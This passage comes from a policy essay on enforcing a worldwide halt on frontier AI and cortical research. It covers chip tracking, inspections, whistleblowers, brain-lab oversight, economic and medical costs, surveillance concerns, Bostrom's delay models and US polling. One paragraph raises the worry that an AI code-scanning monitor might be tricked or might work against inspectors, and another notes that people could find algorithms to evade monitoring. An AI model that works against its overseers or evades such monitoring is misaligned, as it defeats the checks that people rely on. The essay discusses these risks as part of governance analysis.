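Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centers. They think searching might work only for sites with more than 50,000 chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues were more optimistic. They thought intelligence services could probably find sites with about 10,000 H100s, but were unsure about sites with 1,000 and expected those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find.

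#### Progress since 2024

Secure hardware has advanced slowly. In 2025 Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress toward chips that could resist a determined government, and repeated an estimate of two to five more years. Some simpler tools are closer to use:

- *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as usable now, though they take a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring.
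- *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record the data going in and out of a cluster. This gives inspectors raw evidence, but they still need other methods to tell whether the work was legal.
- *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates video tours directed by an auditor as relatively established. It suggests trying out such methods on American export controls first, before any treaty needs them.

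Giving inspectors more access can partly replace better technology. An inspector who is allowed to read a company's code can find out today what secure hardware might report in several years. But this access would show a foreign official some of the most valuable secrets in the country.

Inspectors could monitor training more easily than the use of finished models, because checking use would require knowing about every copy of a model. Companies already scan requests for signs of prohibited uses such as making weapons, and Scher thinks they could easily add AI research to the list. Proving to a foreign government that the scan covers every copy would be much harder.

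### Finding forbidden research

Research on new training methods is harder to detect than chips, which take up space and use electricity, because a new method may begin as an idea and a few small experiments. Scher lists 28 measures that could help enforce a ban on such research and finds that their usefulness depends on who might break it.

#### Known companies

AI companies could keep running their existing models under a ban, and inspectors would know where to find them. The United States has stationed full-time inspectors at its nuclear power plants since 1978, and auditors could work inside AI companies in the same way. Researchers would register their plans in advance and submit papers for review before publishing them. A company might also have to submit regular statements that it was doing no forbidden work, signed by at least five employees from different divisions. These statements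 would be cheap, but Scher expects them to be useless against a company that cheats competently.

An AI system could read all of a company's code and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets better than human review would. Inspectors would still need to know that the system had seen all the code, that nobody had tricked it, and that it was not working against them.

Inspectors could also catch a forbidden discovery when someone tried to use it. A secret team might develop a better method on a few chips but need a large data center to get the full benefit. If inspectors reviewed the code for every large run in monitored data centers, they could notice a method that wasn't on the approved list. This wouldn't help if the team had enough chips of its own.

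#### Secret projects

Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best ways to discover a secret project. Governments could use both immediately. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report fraud 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft treaty would protect informants from retaliation and offer asylum to them and their families. Informants can be decisive, like the Soviet scientist who exposed his country's biological weapons program, but he came forward more than a decade after the program had broken the treaty banning such weapons.

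American and Chinese officials would also interview researchers who used to do work that the halt would ban. The researcher's own government could supervise the interview to prevent abuse, although its presence might also discourage honest answers. Scher would also fund research on lie detection. The CIA already requires its staff to take polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that the tests are reliable, so a bad result could justify only further investigation.

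#### Tracking specialists

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, based partly on counting the names on technical reports. The most important group may be much smaller. In 2025 David Luan, who then led an Amazon AI laboratory, said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a giant computing budget to develop a leading model. Governments could plausibly track where 5,000 people work and notice if several disappeared from public view. Tracking the roughly 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences would be much harder.

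Governments could also pay specialists to work on something else. In 1994 several countries set up the International Science and Technology Center, which found peaceful work for former Soviet weapons scientists.

A legal ban would stop much of the research simply because most people and companies obey the law. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would reduce the total effort on frontier AI research to 1–10% of its earlier level. For a field of 5,000 researchers, that would leave the equivalent of 50 to 500 people, and 500 good researchers with enough chips could still make progress.

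Covert research would remain possible. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster large enough for useful experiments, and considers secret data centers the hardest problem. Tracking people would also become less useful as AI took over more of the research.

### Extending the regime to brain laboratories

The draft does not restrict brain research unless it begins to look like a route to superintelligence. A total halt would end all cortical research, so governments would have to find and inspect the laboratories that do it.

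Perhaps 3,000 to 5,000 laboratories worldwide study the cortex. This rough estimate starts from the Society for Neuroscience, the field's largest professional society, which has more than 30,000 members. If they are a third of the world's neuroscientists, there are about 100,000 in all. If a third to half of those study the cortex, that is 30,000 to 50,000 people, and the estimate assumes ten people per laboratory. These fractions are guesses, and the true number of laboratories could easily be half or twice this estimate.

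By comparison, the IAEA monitors a little over 700 declared nuclear facilities. The number of laboratories would not make inspection impossible, though. A team visiting one a week could see about 50 a year, so 60 to 100 teams could visit them all annually.

Deciding what the teams should look for is harder. In AI, inspectors can concentrate on a few chip factories and the buildings where the chips end up, but brain research has no component comparable to chips. Governments could license electron microscopes, but engineers also use them to study metals and computer chips, and theorists may not need them at all.

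Medicine would make a halt even harder to enforce. When researchers record from neurons during brain surgery, an inspector would have to decide whether each electrode was there for the patient or for science, and often it is there for both. Companies that test brain implants have to record how the implants and the brain affect each other to show that the devices are safe, so a ban on collecting such data would end the trials. To check this, inspectors would need access to patients' records.

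*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supports a medical exception for AI. A similar exception for brain research would cover much of the field, because so much of it has some connection to a disease.

A narrower rule could use the draft's controls on AI chips. The largest brain simulations already need thousands of graphics chips, so the draft would require them to run in monitored buildings. Its limits on training would not apply to a simulation built from a wiring diagram without training, but negotiators could add a limit on the size of brain simulations. They could also license the few facilities able to map large pieces of brain. These two rules would cover most of what whole brain emulation requires without restricting ordinary laboratories and hospitals.

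### A checklist for December 2026

In this table, "partial halt" means a worldwide ban on making general-purpose AI more capable, roughly as in the draft treaty. A total halt requires everything a partial halt does.

| Condition | Needed for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A chip supply that a few governments can control | Partial halt | Met for now |
| Ways to find the largest data centers | Partial halt | Met |
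| A draft treaty on AI with limits and deadlines | Partial halt | Met, as a private proposal |
| American and Chinese willingness to stop | Partial halt | Not met; they have agreed only to talk and to report incidents |
| A register of AI chips in every country | Partial halt | Not met, though governments could start now |
| Ways to tell training from the use of finished models | Partial halt | Being built |
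| Ways to check what people do with existing models | Partial halt | Being built |
| Ways to catch forbidden research at known companies | Partial halt | Being built; auditors and interviews are ready |
| A way to enforce the rules against a nuclear power without risking war | Partial halt | No tested method |
| A register of brain laboratories | Total halt | Not met, though governments could start now |
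| A way to separate forbidden brain research from medicine | Total halt | No known method |
| A reliable way to find small, secret experiments | Total halt | No known method |
| An immediate start everywhere | Total halt | No known method; the draft allows 120 days just to register chips |

A partial halt could hold even if some small experiments went undetected, because 16 hidden H100s would need two years to reach the draft's limit on training. They would need less time if secret researchers found better methods. But even a single experiment on those chips would break a total halt.

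## What a halt would cost

Governments able to enforce a halt might still refuse because of the losses it would cause. People would lose some medical and economic progress and some freedom, and a permanent halt could deprive humanity of much of its future. A partial halt, which here means a worldwide ban on making general-purpose AI more capable, would cause much smaller losses than a total one.

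### Lost benefits of AI

AI already does useful scientific work. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Gains in ordinary jobs are less dramatic. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers and found that an AI assistant, using a much weaker model than today's, helped them solve about 15% more problems per hour.

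People could keep these tools under a partial halt. On the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that most people would hardly notice a ban, because chatbots and self-driving cars could stay and businesses could keep finding uses for them. They suggest making up for lost progress in AI by building more nuclear power plants and letting biochemists do more experiments. They also expect a halt to become less burdensome as verification improves, since inspectors who can recognize dangerous work can permit more of the other work.

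The lost growth could still be large. The world economy produced about $117 trillion in 2025. If better models would have added one percentage point to its annual growth, then after ten years of a partial halt it would be producing at least $10 trillion a year less than it could have. A sudden stop would also hurt investors. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent roughly $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, much of it for AI. Bostrom warns that a pause could cause a recession and make people more inclined to fight over what they already have.

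Kurzweil called giving up technological progress "economic suicide", but he was describing a competitive world, where a country that stopped alone would fall behind its rivals. A worldwide halt would hold all countries back together.

Aguirre argues that people can pursue the benefits that require superhuman systems later, once they judge such systems safe. If so, a halt would only delay those benefits for humanity as a whole, but many individuals would die before receiving them. About 170,000 people die every day, and nobody knows how many of them a superintelligence could save.

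A total halt would also end research on programs that predict protein shapes, read medical scans and forecast the weather, although these programs pose little danger. Existing versions could keep running, but nobody could develop better ones.

### Lost benefits of brain research

Neurological conditions are the leading cause of ill health and disability, according to WHO's *Global status report on neurology*. They affect more than three billion people and kill over 11 million a year (UN News, *WHO calls for greater investment in brain health and care services*, 2025). The conditions that contribute most to death and disability include stroke, migraine, dementia, epilepsy and meningitis (Wang, *WHO calls for urgent action on neurological care*, 2025).

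Cortical research could help with only part of this burden. Doctors prevent many strokes by treating high blood pressure, and meningitis is usually an infection. But research on the cortex has already contributed to several treatments:

- *Cataracts in babies.* In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel closed one eye of newborn kittens for several months and found that most cells in the visual cortex no longer responded to it, even after they reopened it. This helped persuade surgeons to operate on babies with cataracts much earlier.
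- *Depression.* Doctors can treat some patients with magnetic pulses aimed at the prefrontal cortex. American regulators cleared the first such device in 2008.
- *Epilepsy.* An implant approved in the United States in 2013 detects the start of a seizure and interrupts it with small electrical pulses.
- *Loss of speech.* In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, reported on a man whom ALS, a disease of the nerves that control movement, had left almost unable to speak clearly. With 256 electrodes in his cortex, a computer turned his attempts at speech into words with up to 97% accuracy.

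Hubel and Wiesel were studying how the cortex develops, not looking for a better way to treat cataracts. An exception for medical research might not have covered their work, so a halt with such an exception could still prevent future treatments.

Suppose cortical research would eventually prevent 1% of neurological deaths, or 110,000 a year. With about 8.2 billion people alive, a rough calculation suggests that a ban would save as many lives on average as it lost if it lowered the yearly risk of human extinction by about 1 in 75,000. That reduction is small, so the medical benefits of the research do not automatically outweigh the danger, even though counting only deaths leaves out a great deal of disability.

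But most of the ban would probably achieve much less than that. A halt on AI would cover minds trained with discoveries about the cortex, and narrow rules on large brain maps and simulations could cover emulation. Banning the rest of cortical research would only remove the risk that someone would use a published discovery to break the halt on AI. That risk is probably tiny for now, so it makes more sense to leave ordinary brain research alone and reconsider if emulation comes closer.

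### Watching chips and watching people

How much a halt would restrict freedom depends on what inspectors have to watch. An Nvidia H100 costs around $30,000 and needs the power and cooling of a data center, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. Tracking such specialized chips would therefore have little effect on other uses of computers. *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips*, from the same source, adds that nine such chips would cost at least $270,000, so even a very low limit on private ownership would hamper only a few people.

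Critics of Plan A, the proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, have called its chip rules an "Orwellian dystopia" and a "global panopticon". *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that the rules exist so that the United States and China can both know where the chips are without having to trust each other. A government learns very little about its citizens' private lives from the location of a data center.

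This reply is strong today but will weaken as training methods improve. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the question "How would stopping everyone be possible without installing spyware on every computer?" with "By acting soon," because only a few manufacturers now make suitable chips. They also concede that, even if nobody built new models, people could study existing ones and find more efficient algorithms that let them evade monitoring.

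A partial halt would also require some monitoring of people, mainly the several thousand specialists who could build a leading model. A total halt would extend this to tens of thousands of brain researchers and, in some cases, to their patients' records. Governments would also have to monitor ordinary computers to catch every small AI experiment.

#### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In 2019 Bostrom considered how much surveillance a dangerous technology might justify. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or gray, meaning mixed in their effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

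Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, nobody can reliably make countries cooperate, and motives vary so widely that a few people would welcome mass destruction.

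He imagined that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Even if only one person in a million wanted to use one, civilization might not survive without constant surveillance of everyone. In his most extreme example, each person wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behavior, and officers review whatever it flags. He calculated that this would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of the world's economic output.

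Bostrom claimed only that the hypothesis, if true, is a reason to strengthen policing and global governance, not that governments should build such a system. He warned that it could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. People would have to weigh the reason for stronger policing and governance against these dangers.

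Superintelligence could be a black ball, but the surveillance needed to prevent it depends on how hard it is to build. While building it requires an enormous data center, the danger comes from a few governments and companies, and an agreement among them would do more good than watching their citizens. If people could train it on home computers, it would be like the homemade bomb, and a lasting halt might require surveillance of nearly everyone. Restricting research on training methods would delay that point and so help protect privacy, but it would also restrict what scientists may publish.

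#### The fear of permanent tyranny

Some opponents of a halt fear the enforcement more than the technology. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that a global pause would probably fail, and that the institutions needed to make it work would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent global tyranny. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett estimates a 10–50% chance that society will delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed end date. He thinks an indefinite pause would probably need a worldwide police state to last.

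A halt that exempts national security could increase one of the dangers that people hope it will prevent. Bostrom points out that such an exemption would move AI work into the military, where the public has less oversight and a small group might use AI to help it seize power.

But continuing research is not clearly safer for freedom, because whoever controlled a superintelligence might also be able to rule permanently. Plan A is meant to spread power across more companies and countries, Axios reports. A limited agreement that several governments supervise is less likely to end in tyranny than a world authority with access to every computer. The fear of tyranny is therefore a much better argument against a total halt than against an early partial one.

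### Legal limits on suppressing knowledge

Since 1946, American law has restricted information about nuclear weapons from the moment someone produces it, even if that person has never seen a classified document. Such information is called "born secret".

In 1979 the government used this rule against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had relied on unclassified sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked the article in March, but the government dropped its case in September after a newspaper printed similar information. The magazine then published the article. No appeals court decided whether the rule was constitutional.

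Cases about encryption went further toward protecting technical knowledge. In the early 1990s, the government classified strong encryption software as a munition and required a license to export it. Publishing the code on the internet could count as exporting it. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program he had written. A district judge ruled in 1996 that its source code was speech protected by the First Amendment, and an appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The appeals court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing.

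In 2000 another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger. The judges added that courts could consider what the code does when deciding whether the government may regulate it.

AI training code is both a form of expression and a tool. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban publishing or teaching certain training methods, and Americans could challenge that ban in court. Signing the treaty would not settle the matter, because a treaty can't override constitutional rights. The government's case would be strongest if it could show that a particular method endangered everyone, which it could hardly do for all research on the cortex.

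Other restrictions would be easier to defend. A government can regulate chip factories and large training runs without forbidding anyone to discuss them, and it can refuse to fund dangerous research. It could use these powers to carry out much of a partial halt. A total halt would also have to stop privately funded scientists from pursuing and sharing ideas, most of which are harmless.

### Whether permanent stagnation would be a catastrophe

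Bostrom counts a disaster as existential if it wipes out intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanently and drastically limits what that life could become. A permanent halt might meet this definition even if it killed nobody. Bostrom has argued that stopping technological development everywhere would count as an existential catastrophe. A halt to only AI and cortical research would be less severe, because other technologies could still advance. But it might still rule out the best possible futures, and people would have to face other dangers, such as engineered diseases, without a superintelligence to help them.

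How bad stagnation would be is partly a moral question. *Existential risk is badly named*, a forum essay, points out that most ethical views give people a reason to prevent extinction, but how bad stagnation is depends on what kind of future a person wants. Someone who is content for people to keep living much as they do now would see little loss in a permanent halt.

Even people with much greater ambitions for humanity can accept a long delay. In 2003 Bostrom estimated that each second of delay in settling the surrounding galaxies forfeits more than ten trillion potential human lives. He still concluded that people who want as many good lives as possible should care about safety far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, and 1% of a billion years is ten million years, so lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than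 ten million years.

In his 2026 working paper, Bostrom instead considers only people alive today. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. People now have about 40 years left on average, and he assumes that superintelligence could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which means a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only options are to build it now or never, building it gives people more years on average as long as the risk of extinction is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

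#### A worked example

Suppose that building superintelligence now carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, and that a 20-year partial halt gives safety researchers time to lower the risk to 5%. In Bostrom's simplest model, each person has a constant death rate of one in 40 a year until someone builds superintelligence. About 39% of people would then die during the halt. The average number of years left is:

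- *Build now:* 0.80 × 1,400 = 1,120 years.
- *Halt for 20 years:* 15.7 years during the halt, plus 0.61 × 0.95 × 1,400 years after it, or about 822 years in total.

For people alive today, building now looks much better. The table changes one assumption at a time. In its last two rows, a permanent halt counts as a complete failure to reach a flourishing future.

| What is measured | Build now | 20-year halt | Permanent halt |
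|---|---|---|---|
| Years left on average, with Bostrom's assumptions | 1,120 | 822 | 40 |
| The same, if 15% of people die during the halt | 1,120 | 1,149 | 40 |
| The same, if superintelligence raises life expectancy only to 60 years | 48 | 50 | 40 |
| Chance of a long, flourishing future | 80% | 95% | 0% |
| The same, with a 20% chance that the halt never ends | 80% | 76% | 0% |

The constant death rate makes waiting look worse than it is. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 1.2 billion people would die in 20 years, or about 15% of the population rather than 39%. The halt comes out slightly ahead with that figure, and also if superintelligence extends life by only 20 years. For people alive today, the result depends mainly on how many would die while waiting and how much longer the survivors would live.

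For people who care most about the long-term future, the length of a halt matters little compared with whether it ends. With these numbers, a 20-year halt is worthwhile only if its chance of becoming permanent is below about 16%. If the halt lowered the risk of extinction only to 15%, that limit would fall to about 6%. If a stagnant future were half as good as a flourishing one, the limit would rise to 33%.

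Bostrom says officials who keep extending a halt are like a swimmer who always intends to enter the cold water, but never right now. These officials may also be healthy enough to think they can wait.

A total halt does worse in this example because it would stop most of the safety research. If the risk were still 20% after 20 years, people would have suffered the losses from the delay without getting a safer superintelligence.

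Some people object to settling the question by averages. In Bostrom's model, a 97% chance of killing everyone is equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Many people who might accept the gamble would find the certain killing monstrous. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65, calls the case for moving quickly abhorrent.

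### What the public would accept

US polls consistently show support for slowing AI down, but how many people support a ban depends on the question's wording and the alternatives offered.

- *A temporary pause, summer 2025.* In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, 67% of adults favored and 16% opposed a temporary pause on developing AI "that can outperform humans at most tasks" until stronger regulations are in place.
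- *A pause until AI is safe, October 2025.* Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 64% wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe. The institute's press release, by Hardin, describes the 64% as people who think nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.
- *Care or speed, December 2025.* About eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development to manage risks, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*.
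- *Rules or a ban, June 2026.* In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), likely voters preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66% to 21%. When the alternative was no regulation, they preferred a temporary ban, lasting until research proves such systems safe, by 63% to 17%.
- *Slowing or stopping, September 2026.* Very few adults wanted to stop AI completely, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Most thought the United States needed AI to compete and had to develop it faster than China.
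- *The current pace, autumn 2026.* Asked about the speed of AI development, 64% of adults said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

The June results suggest that many people who choose a ban mainly want some kind of regulation. They may still support stopping the most dangerous work. In the same poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Such a rule would act as a ban for as long as companies could not show this.

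People can also support a limit without expecting it to work. In a survey, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that most Americans still expected someone to develop superhuman AI.

These questions do not mention slower growth, inspections or restrictions on what scientists may publish, so people might be less willing to accept a halt once they knew it would involve these. The questions also leave out brain research, and only Americans answered them. The answers are fairly good evidence that American voters would tolerate a partial halt, but no evidence that people anywhere would accept a total one.
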